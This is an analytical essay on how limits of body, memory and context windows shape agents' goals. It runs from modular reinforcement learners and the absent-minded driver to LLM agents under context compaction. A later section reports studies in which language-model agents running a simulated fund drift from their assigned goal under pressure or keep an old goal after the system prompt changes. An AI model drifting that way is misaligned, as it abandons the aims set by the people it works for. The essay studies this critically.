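Like resistance to reconsideration in a planner, the boost makes an animal more persistent but somewhat less consistent, because the same needs can lead to different choices. With hunger at 50 and thirst at 55, an animal keeps eating if it is already eating and keeps drinking if it is already drinking.

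A single body can also do some things at the same time. Redgrave and colleagues remark that most people can walk and chew gum, because legs and jaws are separate output channels. Each channel could have its own selector. But some possible combinations are unwise, such as walking forwards while looking backwards, so Redgrave and colleagues argue for at least one higher level of control. The top level would choose a general course of action, such as fleeing, and lower levels would choose the movements to carry it out. The animal's legs and eyes would then serve the same aim for as long as it was fleeing.

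### One learner or one for each need

A learning agent whose drives compete for one body could merge all its needs into a single reward and learn to maximise that, or it could learn about each need separately and combine the results only when choosing an action. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches. The agents moved around a grid containing four resources. Each agent had four internal levels, comparable to the body's levels of water and sugar. Each level started at 0.5, fell by 0.004 per step and had a target of 5.

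The single learner earned rewards for reducing a combined measure of how far the four levels were from their targets. The modular agent had four learners, each rewarded for only one level. Each learner estimated the value of every possible move, and the agent usually took the move with the highest total. Both designs had about 1.09 million parameters, so neither had an advantage in storage. The researchers tuned the settings for the single learner and then used them for both designs.

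Learning agents commonly begin with a period of random moves to discover more of their world. The single learner improved as the researchers lengthened this period, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single learners when the period lasted just one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that its internal conflicts made it explore. When the learner for one resource determines the agent's move, the agent goes to places where the other learners would not have led it, and they learn from what it finds there.

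The modular agents also brought their levels under control sooner. Halfway through the 30,000 steps, the researchers fixed one level at 20, a value the agents had never encountered. Averaged over 50 agents of each kind, the other three levels stayed steady in the modular agents but drifted in the single learners and did not clearly recover.

Part of that last result may come from the formula for the combined measure, which raises each deviation to the fourth power, adds the four results and takes the square root. If only one level is off target, by 1, correcting it lowers the measure by 1. But if another level is stuck at 20, which is 15 from its target, it contributes 15<sup>4</sup>, or 50,625. The same correction then lowers the measure from √50,626 to √50,625, a difference of about 0.002. If the stuck level stayed in the formula, the single learner had almost nothing to gain from looking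 after the others. A single learner whose reward was the plain sum of the four separate rewards would have been a fairer comparison.

In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Dulberg and colleagues extended the work to various environments. Modular agents again explored without special encouragement and coped better with change, and they kept their levels stable as the number of needs grew. The researchers attribute these advantages partly to a more efficient representation of the problem. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* explains that, in general, a single learner's computation grows exponentially with the number of variables it tracks. If each of four needs has ten possible levels, a single learner has 10,000 combinations to learn about. Four learners that each tracked one need would have only 40 cases in total, although in the 2022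 experiment every learner received all four levels as input.

These results count against the idea that limited capacity favours merging every aim into one, since the modular agent, with four separate aims, did better with the same number of parameters. Its four learners still shared a scale, because adding up their estimates treats a point from one as equal to a point from another. The agent can therefore use the totals to choose between moves without needing a single reward that covers all its needs.

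Subagents can also make decisions together without a shared scale. *Selection processes for subagents* gives the example of a financial market, which permits a trade only if it leaves no participant worse off. A money pump cannot exploit such a market, yet in general no single utility function over states of the world explains its behaviour. Suppose hunger and thirst each had a veto over an agent's trades. The agent would refuse to swap a loaf for a bottle of water, or the bottle for the loaf. It would still refuse if a few crumbs were added to either side, so it isn't indifferent between them. Its preferences are incomplete, which violates one of the expected utility axioms without making it exploitable.

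Vetoes work for trades because the agent can keep what it has. They work badly when an agent stands halfway between food and water, because a deadlock means dying of hunger and thirst. Having a single body therefore does require some procedure for breaking deadlocks in time, though a coin toss would be enough.

### Agents that can run many copies

A computer program can loosen both limits by running several copies of itself. Korsgaard leaves room for something similar, since she says the human body is the basic unit of agency only given present technology. She considers Thomas Nagel's imaginary society, in which people are replicated in new matter every year, and would count each series of replicas as one person because it could carry out unified plans and keep up relationships. *Minimum Viable Interiority* discusses what it would take to build one individual out of many components in AI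 systems that orchestrate many agents.

A more practical test, based on the definition of the selection problem, is whether the copies compete for anything. Ten copies of a booking assistant that arrange trips for ten customers with separate budgets can pursue ten different goals indefinitely. If they all draw on one bank account, the account limits them as a single body would, and they need some way to decide which bookings go ahead. The wiring arithmetic then applies to messages. Ten copies that each negotiate directly with all the others need 90 one-way channels, but only 20 if they go through a coordinator. As in the brain, the coordinator could let the most urgent request through, so sharing an account does not give the copies a common goal.

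Copies also weaken the argument from limited time, since one can reconsider a plan while another carries it out. But a plan takes more work to change when many copies rely on it. Suppose ten copies are writing parts of a program that exchange data in an agreed format. One of them finds a format that would save it an hour of work but add ten minutes of work for each of the others. The change would add half an hour of work overall, even if finding and assessing the new format took no time. The copies have a reason to keep to their shared plan that a single fast agent would not have, but only until they finish the program.

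## Limited memory

An agent can keep to a plan only if it remembers having one. Limited memory of its past might make an agent more coherent by forcing it to reduce a long history to the few facts that matter, but the agent might also forget what it has done and undo it.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove that any successful regulator needs a model of the system it controls. The regulator responds to the system's state, as a control tower responds to the positions of aircraft, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. They counted a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and they measured unpredictability by entropy, the average number of bits needed to report the outcome.

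Suppose a regulator responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could make outcomes more predictable overall by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common. The best regulator therefore always gets the same outcome from the same state. If several responses produce that outcome, it can always use the same one and do equally well. The simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response to each state, which is all Conant and Ashby meant by a model. They accepted that some equally successful regulators are not models, but considered these needlessly complex.

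This result is much weaker than the title suggests. A cook who leaves every dish in a hot oven for ten hours gets charcoal whatever the ingredients. The cook is an ideal regulator because the outcome is perfectly predictable, and counts as a model of the ingredients because the response to each set of them is fixed. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also objects that the supposed model can assign the same action to every state. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct.

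### A small memory and an unknown task

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, repairs the argument by limiting the agent's memory. The agent receives information in two rounds. After the first, it stores something and loses the rest. In the second, it learns which task it faces, and it must then act on what it stored. A day nurse writing a handover note is in this position, because nobody knows yet which patients will need attention that night.

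Wentworth assumes that the agent acts optimally, that it stores as little as it can while doing so, and that the possible tasks are varied enough. This last condition means that whenever two histories justify different beliefs about the world, at least one task has a different best response under each. The agent's memory must then distinguish histories exactly when they justify different beliefs. Treating such histories alike would lead to a mistake in some task, while recording any other difference would waste memory, because histories that justify the same beliefs call for the same response to every task.

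A coin can illustrate this. It lands heads either three times in four or one time in four, with equal chances, and the agent watches three tosses. There are eight possible sequences, but only the number of heads matters. After three heads the odds are 27 to 1 that the coin favours heads, and after two they are 3 to 1. After one or none, the same odds apply in reverse. The agent then receives one of three offers:

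- an even bet on which side the coin favours;
- a bet that wins $1 if the coin favours heads and loses $5 if it favours tails;
- the same bet with heads and tails reversed.

One bit recording the majority is enough for the even bet. The second bet is worth taking after three heads but not after two, and the third is worth taking after no heads but not after one. An agent that might receive any of these offers needs four memory states, or two bits, to record the number of heads, but it can forget the order.

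The agent needs the second bit only because it doesn't know which offer is coming. If it recorded only the majority and then received the second offer, it would gain about 3 cents per game on average instead of 17. But an agent that knew the second offer was coming could use a single bit to record whether all three tosses were heads, and would still average about 17 cents.

The two bits describe the coin but don't specify a goal. An agent that wanted to lose money would store the same two bits and give the opposite answers. The offer determines what counts as winning, just as whoever typed in the grid robot's destination determined where it should go. Wentworth compares the result to Hubinger and colleagues' argument that a shortage of capacity can force a network to search, but the proof covers only the model. The proof also requires a memory limit of exactly two bits, because an agent with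 more could store the raw tosses and one with less could not act optimally.

Nayebi considers agents that fall short of the optimum. Suppose an agent's memory is in the same state after two different histories, and a certain bet succeeds 75% of the time after one and 25% after the other. If the agent takes the bet, it does as well as possible after the first history, but after the second it succeeds only a third as often as it could have. If it bets the other way, the reverse is true. Averaged over the two histories, it loses a third of the attainable success. If such cases make up a tenth of the evaluation, its average shortfall is at least 3.3%, so an agent with a smaller shortfall must tell some of these histories apart. Nayebi adds that no theorem can guarantee that an agent keeps distinctions its goals never test.

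One of Nayebi's corollaries bears more directly on goals. If the same question calls for opposite answers in two regimes, a successful agent must remember which regime it is in, even when its latest observation doesn't reveal it. Nayebi compares such memories to emotions and bodily drives, which influence behaviour across many tasks. An instruction can work similarly. A courier who hears an address once, in the morning, needs it at every later junction, so a courier with limited memory has reason to forget almost anything else first. Limited memory is therefore a reason to expect an agent to keep the aims it already has, but it doesn't supply those aims.

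### World models without a memory limit

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion about world models in a different way. People use the term "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another.

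Their agent sees the whole state of its world and receives a goal as input, such as visiting certain places in a certain order. For every goal with up to *n* steps, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They proved that anyone who can give this agent goals and see its actions can work out the probabilities that govern its world.

Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts. A questioner gives the agent a choice of two goals for its next ten attempts: open the door at most *k* times, or open it more than *k* times. The agent has to commit itself with its first action. An ideal agent chooses "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 6 and "at most *k*" from 7 onwards, which reveals that the door opens about seven times in ten. For a transition with true probability *P*, the error of the estimate is at most

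√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

With *P* at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, this is about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of 201 steps. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. By contrast, they proved that an agent can be optimal for goals it must achieve on the next step without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

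The proof does not rely on memory limits. Richens and colleagues use "bounded" to describe limits on an agent's failure rate and the length of its goals, but the agent may consult its entire history. A giant lookup table with a good action for every goal and history would contain a world model in their sense. They say the theorem shows only that the policy encodes the information, not that the agent plans with it. The theorem also does not show whether an agent has aims of its own, because the questioner supplies every goal.

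*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state, as long as δ is below one half. Cifuentes acknowledges that the extension is strange in one respect, which is that an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, because the goals concern the true state of the world. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

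### The absent-minded driver

An agent that forgets its actions may disagree with its own plan. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example. A driver in a bar plans the trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and continuing past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look identical, and the driver knows that on reaching one they will not remember whether they have already passed the other.

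A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. Randomising does better. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, the trip is worth

*p*<sup>2</sup> + 4*p*(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3*p*<sup>2</sup>,

which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders. Under this plan they always reach the first exit and reach the second two times in three, so the chance that this is the first is 0.6. If the driver can choose a new *p* for the rest of the trip, its expected value is

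0.6(4*p* − 3*p*<sup>2</sup>) + 0.4(4 − 3*p*).

This is 1.6 for the original plan but 1.8 for *p* = 1/3, so the driver wants to exit more often. Yet a driver who always continued with probability 1/3 would average only 1. The driver was certain to reach an exit and still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, so neither new information nor a new preference explains why the driver no longer wants to follow the plan.

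Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, and must take their behaviour at the other as given. Suppose the driver continues with probability *q* here and 2/3 at the other exit. If this is the first exit, continuing is worth 2 on average, so the expected value is

0.6 × 2*q* + 0.4(4 − 3*q*) = 1.6,

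whatever *q* is. The driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, compare this with other replies that also lead to exiting one time in three. Gilboa treats the driver as two agents with the same interests, each taking the other's behaviour as fixed. Halpern lets the driver reconsider only at the first exit. Battigalli lets the driver revise future actions only in situations the original plan would never reach. Lipman describes an alternative in which the driver expects their current choice to apply at any later exit too. Changing *p* then also changes how likely it is that this is the first exit, and the only choice consistent with this reasoning is to exit with probability 5/9. That plan is worth about 1.19, less than the original.

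Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded that any of these is the one correct answer. They ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when he will face the same situation at the next exit. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* constructs variants in which the plan that is best before the drive is not optimal on the road, even by the standard of Aumann and colleagues.

The dispute matters less for an agent trained on the scores of whole trips. Such training favours continuing with probability 2/3, whether or not the agent could defend that choice at an exit. An agent that works out its policy afresh at each exit may reason its way to a worse plan. One bit of memory would solve the problem for either agent. A driver who could tie a knot in a handkerchief at the first exit would always get home, for a value of 4, but Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such aids.

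### Random choices and stubborn opinions

Piccione and Rubinstein credit J. R. Isbell with proving in 1957 that randomising can beat every fixed plan only if an agent cannot tell apart two points on the same path. Any agent with finite memory and no clock will eventually reach two such points. An agent with five memory states, for example, must be in the same state at two of any six moments, and it may see the same thing at both.

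Cifuentes gives an example that works like a corridor with two identical doors, where the first opens with a push and the second with a pull. Someone with no memory who always pushes gets stuck at the second door, and someone who always pulls never passes the first. Someone who tosses a coin before each attempt gets through both, after four attempts on average. In *Why Be Random?* (2021), Thomas Icard uses limited memory to explain why random behaviour can be rational. Decision theorists usually argue that randomising is rational only for breaking ties, because an agent with unlimited resources could do just as well by choosing the best option outright.

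In *Learning with Finite Memory* (1970), Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover worked out how well an agent with finite memory can learn. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and an agent must guess which after each toss. The agent remembers only its current position in a row of five. It moves one step right after heads and one step left after tails, unless it is already at that end. It guesses that the chance of heads is 60% if it is right of the middle and 40% if it is left of the middle, and it guesses at random in the middle. In the long run, it guesses wrong 27.5% of the time, and seeing more tosses does not lower that rate.

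The agent does better if, at either end position, it moves back after only one in a hundred contrary tosses, picked at random. Its long-run error then falls to about 17%, close to the minimum of 16.5% that Hellman and Cover's formula gives for five states. The random choice replaces a counter, which would need more memory. In a paper the following year, Hellman and Cover proved that for any memory size there are problems on which every deterministic agent of that size does little better than guessing, while a randomising agent with two states is almost always right.

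Andrea Wilson's *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014) uses a similar model to explain stubbornness. An agent with few memory states does best if it rarely leaves the extreme ones, so it ignores most evidence against a strong opinion. Two such agents can see the same evidence and still disagree for a long time because their first impressions differed. A shortage of memory therefore favours persistent beliefs. But the agent with five states never settles on the truth, and spends about a sixth of its time at the wrong extreme.

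In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) describe an agent that predicts each digit in a series of zeros and ones before it appears. The chance that a digit differs from the previous one is fixed but unknown. With unlimited memory, the agent would eventually learn this chance. With one bit, it can store only the latest digit, so it can't retain what it learns about the chance and has to rely on its initial assumption. If the chance is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2, the average is 0.55, so the agent always predicts a change. It is right 55% of the time on average, compared with 85% for an agent that has learned which chance applies.

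Kumar and colleagues call this the best policy for one bit, but a policy that randomises does better. The agent can store its latest prediction instead of the latest digit. If the prediction turns out right, the agent predicts a change next, and if not, it tosses a coin. It is right 83% of the time when the chance is 0.9 and 38% when it is 0.2, or 61% on average. Being right is some evidence that changes are common, so the stored prediction tells the agent a little about the unknown chance. The agent still never does as well as one that has learned the chance. Kumar and colleagues conclude that limited memory can give an agent a reason to keep forgetting and relearning even in a world that never changes.

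### Beliefs in fragments

An agent with room for many beliefs still has to find the contradictions among them. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered checking 138 independent propositions with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. The table has 2<sup>138</sup> rows, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>41</sup>. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. The computer would not finish in 20 billion years, which was then an estimate of the age of the universe.

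The calculation is about computing time more than memory, and a truth table is the slowest sensible method. Modern programs can often handle thousands of propositions by exploiting patterns in them. Limited memory makes the problem harder for people because they can compare only the beliefs they have in mind at the same time.

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs were in fragments, that different fragments guided him in different situations, and that he never drew on the whole set at once.

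Keeping beliefs in fragments reduces the work of checking them for contradictions. Ten thousand beliefs make about 50 million pairs, but an agent that sorts them into 100 compartments of 100 and compares only beliefs in the same compartment has about 495,000 to check. The agent will miss contradictions between compartments. Even checking every pair would have missed Lewis's mistake, since any two of his three beliefs are compatible.

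Andy Egan argues in *Seeing and Believing* (2008) that dividing beliefs into separate fragments can be useful even to a mind with unlimited processing power, because if perception sometimes produces false beliefs automatically, the division stops them from spreading. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, in *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), propose describing a mind by what information it can use for which purpose, rather than by a single list of what it knows. For instance, many people cannot think of an English word that ends in "mt" but agree immediately that "dreamt" does.

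An agent with fragmented beliefs can still have the same goals in every fragment. Lewis presumably wanted to reach the same places whichever fragment he was using. But the agent's choices can be inconsistent. Suppose someone thinks rain is 80% likely when planning a picnic and 20% likely when planning the journey to work. They might pay 70 cents for a ticket that yields $1 if it rains while planning the picnic, and later sell it for 30 cents while planning the journey. They wanted more money both times, but they lost 40 cents, and no single probability of rain justifies both trades.

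This reply assumes that every fragment has access to the aim. An agent that stores its aims in the same memory as its beliefs may fail to retrieve the aims too, like someone who resolves to save money while reading a bank statement and doesn't remember the resolution in a shop. Short aims are easier to protect because they take less memory to copy. The grid robot's destination took 7 bits, so an agent could copy it into each of 100 compartments using 700 bits in total. If an aim takes a page to state, the agent has to choose between copying it everywhere and keeping other things it needs to know.

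## Language model agents with a finite context window

An agent built on a language model stores its aims as text. The model's weights stay the same while it works, so all its information about a particular job has to fit in its context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a bug in a program. The text begins with a system prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's description of the bug. The agent may then write a plan. As it opens files, runs tests and edits code, the surrounding software adds each command and its result to the text, and the model processes the whole text again before producing the next step.

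If the window holds 200,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, it is full after 100 steps. A one-sentence request takes perhaps 30 tokens, so the agent always has room for it. The limit affects how much the agent can keep of everything else, including the plan, the user's decisions along the way and the record of what the agent has already done.

### Making room

Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Savings*, describe three basic ways of freeing space. Eviction deletes the oldest messages. Clearing keeps the agent's own messages but replaces old tool results, such as the contents of a file, with a short placeholder. Compaction replaces older text with a summary written by a language model. In a record they cite of 13 million sessions with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, sessions that needed compaction accounted for 44.2% of all tokens, and the median compaction removed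 72.8% of the context.

Every method tested leaves the system prompt and the user's task unchanged, yet many made the agent less successful. When a Qwen model worked on bugs from real software projects, clearing old tool results cut token use to 57% of the original amount and barely changed the success rate. Summarising the history saved about as many tokens but lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. On a set of command-line tasks, 11 of 12 methods lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 points. The agent could read its goal throughout, so these failures must have had a cause other than losing the goal, such as missing information or a misleading summary.

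Shortening an agent's instructions does little harm at first and then a great deal. Hou and Yang (2026), in *Control Under Compression*, compressed the system prompts of nine agents that handled jobs such as refund requests and calendar bookings. With the full prompt, the agents succeeded in 93.8% of runs. With 75% of the text, the two best compression methods still gave about 92%. With 35%, success ranged from 17% to 47% depending on the method, and with 10% no method reached 12%. Nearly 80% of all failures were in tool use, and another 20% occurred because the software could not parse the agent's output. The agents seem mostly to have lost the knowledge of how to do the job, rather than taken up a different one.

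An agent can sometimes recover information lost from its context by looking it up again. Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, gave three models planning tasks with a limit of 24 turns and kept only the latest part of their history. GPT-5.5 completed 80% of tasks with its full history and 85% with a fifth of it, not a significant difference, but its average number of look-up calls rose from 21 to 64. The agent kept its aim and used the extra calls to find out the state of the task again. A DeepSeek model completed significantly fewer tasks, but only when Liu cut its history to a tenth. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent can observe the relevant objects directly, the same kind of compression caused no surge in look-ups.

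### Lost constraints

Some information exists only in the conversation. If a client mentions once that a project must not use a certain database, that constraint will not appear in any file or test result. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, placed 20 such constraints in a simulated 88-turn conversation. Each differed from the usual choice, such as retrying a failed request seven times instead of three. A model then summarised the conversation, did more work and summarised again. On average over five runs, 91% of the constraints survived one round of compaction, 62% survived two and 46% survived three.

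The second round therefore removed about a third of the remaining constraints, and the third round removed about a quarter. If each later round also removed a quarter, about four of the 20 would remain after six rounds.

Where the agent had lost a constraint, it went back to the usual choice and carried on confidently, giving no sign that anything was missing. But in a separate test, Zahn and Chana compressed 2,000 made-up facts about drugs to a thirty-seventh of their length and asked the model about 20 of them. It answered eight questions correctly and said that it no longer had the information for the other twelve. A question about a missing fact exposes the gap, but nothing prompts an agent to check whether it has forgotten a rule. The agent kept its broad aim of building the software but lost about half of the conditions the user had attached to it.

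Zahn and Chana propose a rival memory system that stores each fact as a separate database entry, and it scored 100% on the same tests. They therefore had a reason to choose tests on which compaction does badly. Their figures also vary a lot. Claude recalled 40% of the facts after 37-fold compression in the test above, but in another test Claude Sonnet 4.5 recalled none after fivefold compression. Zahn and Chana acknowledge that commercial products may compact text differently from their experiment. A simple remedy is to put the constraints in the system prompt, where all the methods that Satish and colleagues tested would preserve them.

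### Plans without a record of progress

A plan seems worth protecting in the same way, since on Bratman's account it saves thought only if the agent sticks to it. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tested protecting the plan of a Llama-3.1-70B agent doing household tasks in ALFWorld, such as heating an object and putting it away. With its full history, the agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs. When the software kept only the system prompt and the four latest messages, success fell to 22.0%. The success rate was 20.7% when the software also kept the plan, and 24.7% when the agent was reminded of the plan about six times per run.

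Each figure comes from 150 runs, five on each of 30 tasks, so 22.0% and 20.7% differ by only two runs. Mehta and Datta no longer had the results for individual tasks and could not calculate margins of error. They add that the compressed versions kept different amounts of text and that the agent used a different prompt from the one in their main experiment. Eviction removed observations and actions as well as the plan, so the fall from 56.7% is not evidence that losing the plan hurt performance.

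Keeping the plan didn't help because a plan to find a mug, heat it and put it on a shelf is of little use to an agent that can't remember which drawers it has opened or whether it has heated the mug. In a further test on 30 tasks, repeatedly putting the plan back into the context changed the number of solved tasks by at most one.

To measure how much the plan affects the model's computation, the main experiment replayed each run with and without the exchange in which the model stated its plan, and compared the model's internal activity just before each action. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the two versions differed by 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. By the second action, both histories contained a step that the agent had taken with the plan in its context, so removing the plan may have made less difference. The comparison is imperfect because the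 two histories also differed in length. In an exploratory test with another model, Qwen3, the difference grew over time instead.

### Goal drift with the goal still in view

An agent can also abandon a goal that is still in its context window. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every quarter, the agent saw new prices and bought or sold shares. Some companies suited its goal and others a competing goal, such as profit. The agent also received news reports and emails from staff and investors, which contained arguments for the competing goal but no direct instruction to switch.

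The researchers measured drift through action by how much pressure reduced the share of its budget that the agent invested in the right companies. If that share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the agent scored 0.2. After 30 quarters, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its only goal and that it should completely ignore the other one greatly reduced drift in every case. The scores under the weaker prompt are hard to interpret because an email from an investor could be a legitimate reason to reconsider what the fund is for, so an agent that gives way may be deferring to the people it works for.

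A harder test asked the agent to pursue profit until the fund met a target, such as a certain size, and then to return to cutting emissions. The researchers also measured drift through inaction, or failing to sell the high-emission shares from the first phase. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never misdirected new money after the switch, even when the first phase lasted 64 quarters and took up more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest cases it left a few old shares unsold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. Yet under the weaker profit prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been one of the two least steady models, with a score above 0.9, so steadiness in one setting did not reliably predict steadiness in another.

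The researchers combined this test with emails and news reports and asked the agents at the end what their goal was. The agents' answers largely matched their behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while GPT-4o mini named one in most runs.

The original instructions stayed in the context window throughout, so a shortage of context does not explain this drift. To test whether distance from the instructions caused it, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case. They then kept the user's messages from the first phase but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift grew with the number of these replies. This suggests that the models were imitating their own earlier behaviour in the transcript, although most of the supporting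 correlations were not statistically significant.

Newer models drift much less under the original pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters and had each newer model continue from its transcript. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B generally drifted further in the same direction. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but didn't follow it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

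When given a long transcript in which GPT-4o mini had failed to switch goals properly, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten quarters. Most of the others bought the right shares with new money but did not sell the old ones. The inherited transcript had a weaker effect, and most models recovered from it, in a simulated emergency room where the agent had to put insured patients first despite pressure to go by medical need.

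Another experiment by Menon and colleagues resembles the rough test for an internal goal, in which only the target changes. After the models had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to call for lower emissions and left the rest of the transcript unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched too. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether these two models missed the change or chose to ignore it. An observer who didn't know about the new prompt would have considered them highly persistent, but they were continuing their past behaviour, much as an animal does out of habit.

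If agents copy their own past, a shorter memory might make them steadier, but neither of these studies tested this by compacting the transcripts. *Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from removing a model's earlier reasoning from its context. On questions that require combining facts from several articles, the share of fully correct answers fell by 9 to 23 percentage points in four models. On simulated science tasks, one model improved from solving 3 of 88 to 20. Another model, working through chains of science tasks, solved 17 of 96 new tasks when it carried over its history from earlier tasks and 30 when it started each one afresh.

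### What a goal does for a small memory

An agent that has to discard most of its context can use its goal to decide what to keep. In *GACC-Bench*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They gave language models long documents and records of coding sessions to compress, together with a high-level goal. For a study of government seizures of private property in New York City, one goal was to compare the city with national trends, and another was to understand the statistical evidence for a decline in seizures. A reader model then used only the compressed text to answer questions related to the goal, which the compressor never saw.

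When the compressed text was limited to 20% of the original length, the reader answered 61.44% of questions correctly if the compressor knew the goal and 42.55% if it did not. The reader answered every question correctly for 19.35% of goals when the compressor knew the goal and 6.45% when it did not. These figures come from a subset of the benchmark with 124 goals. On the whole benchmark, accuracy with the uncompressed text was 99.38%, so compression greatly reduced accuracy even when the compressor knew the goal.

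Liu and colleagues also gave the compressor a different goal for the same document. When the compressor could keep 5% or 10% of the text, all six models they tested did worse with this wrong goal than with no goal. At 10%, for example, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 57% with the right goal, 27% with no goal and 20% with the wrong one.

A simple model gives the same ordering. Suppose a document contains 100 facts, each of ten goals requires a different ten of them, and the agent has room for 20. Without a goal, it keeps on average two of the ten facts it will need. With the right goal, it keeps all ten. With the wrong goal, it fills ten places with facts for that goal and the other ten from the remaining 90 facts, so it keeps on average about 1.1 of the ten it needs. If the agent has room for all 100 facts, the goal makes no difference.

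Limited space makes a goal more useful here, but it does not create one. Liu and colleagues supplied every goal. Compressors given different goals for the same document had equally little space, so the limit can't explain which goal each one served. Compressors without a goal had the same limit and kept less of what the reader needed.

But scarcity could favour keeping an agent's existing goal. In the simple model, an agent that compresses the document for one goal and then switches to another has, on average, 1.1 of the ten facts it needs, whereas an agent that keeps its first goal has all ten. Compaction therefore makes it harder to switch goals unless the agent can reread the document. This gives the agent a reason to keep its goal until the job is done, but the reason applies equally to a goal it has misunderstood.

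### Agents trained to work in a small window

The compressors in GACC-Bench were general-purpose models following a prompt. An agent trained under a tight limit can learn its own ways of coping, so it is a better test of whether the limit shapes goals. *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes several such agents, including MemAgent and MEM1, two from 2025 that were trained with reinforcement learning. MemAgent reads a document in segments and overwrites a fixed-length memory as it goes, while MEM1 updates a compact record of its progress at every turn.

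In *ContextBudget*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer several unrelated questions in one session by searching for information. Before each search result arrives, the agent is told the result's length and how much room remains in its context. It can then leave its history alone or merge part or all of it into a summary. Its reward is the accuracy of its answers, or zero if its context ever exceeds the limit. During training, the researchers lowered the limit from 8,000 tokens to 4,000.

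A version with 7 billion parameters, tested on 32 questions at once with 8,000 tokens of context, scored 2.9 out of 32, compared with 0.3 before training and 1.2 for MEM1. An agent trained with a constant limit of 8,000 tokens scored 1.3 on the same test. The tighter limit in training therefore improved performance on sessions with many questions, even when the agent later had more context. On sessions with two questions, the constant limit did slightly better, scoring 0.97 against 0.91. Choosing between the two limits at random during training gave the worst results overall.

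The agent learned when and how much to summarise. It summarised less often than MEM1 when it had few questions and about twice as often when it had 32. Wu and colleagues attribute MEM1's low scores on long lists of questions partly to answering too early, so the new agent may also have worked through its list more persistently. But the user supplied the list, and the reward depended only on answering the questions correctly within the limit.

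Zhang and colleagues' agent has 8 billion parameters and answers questions about books of up to 2.5 million tokens, but never holds more than 20,000 tokens in its context. It can write notes at any time about its findings, its mistakes and its next steps. When the window fills, the software opens a new one containing the original question, the instructions for using the tools and the saved notes, so the agent loses anything it has not written down.

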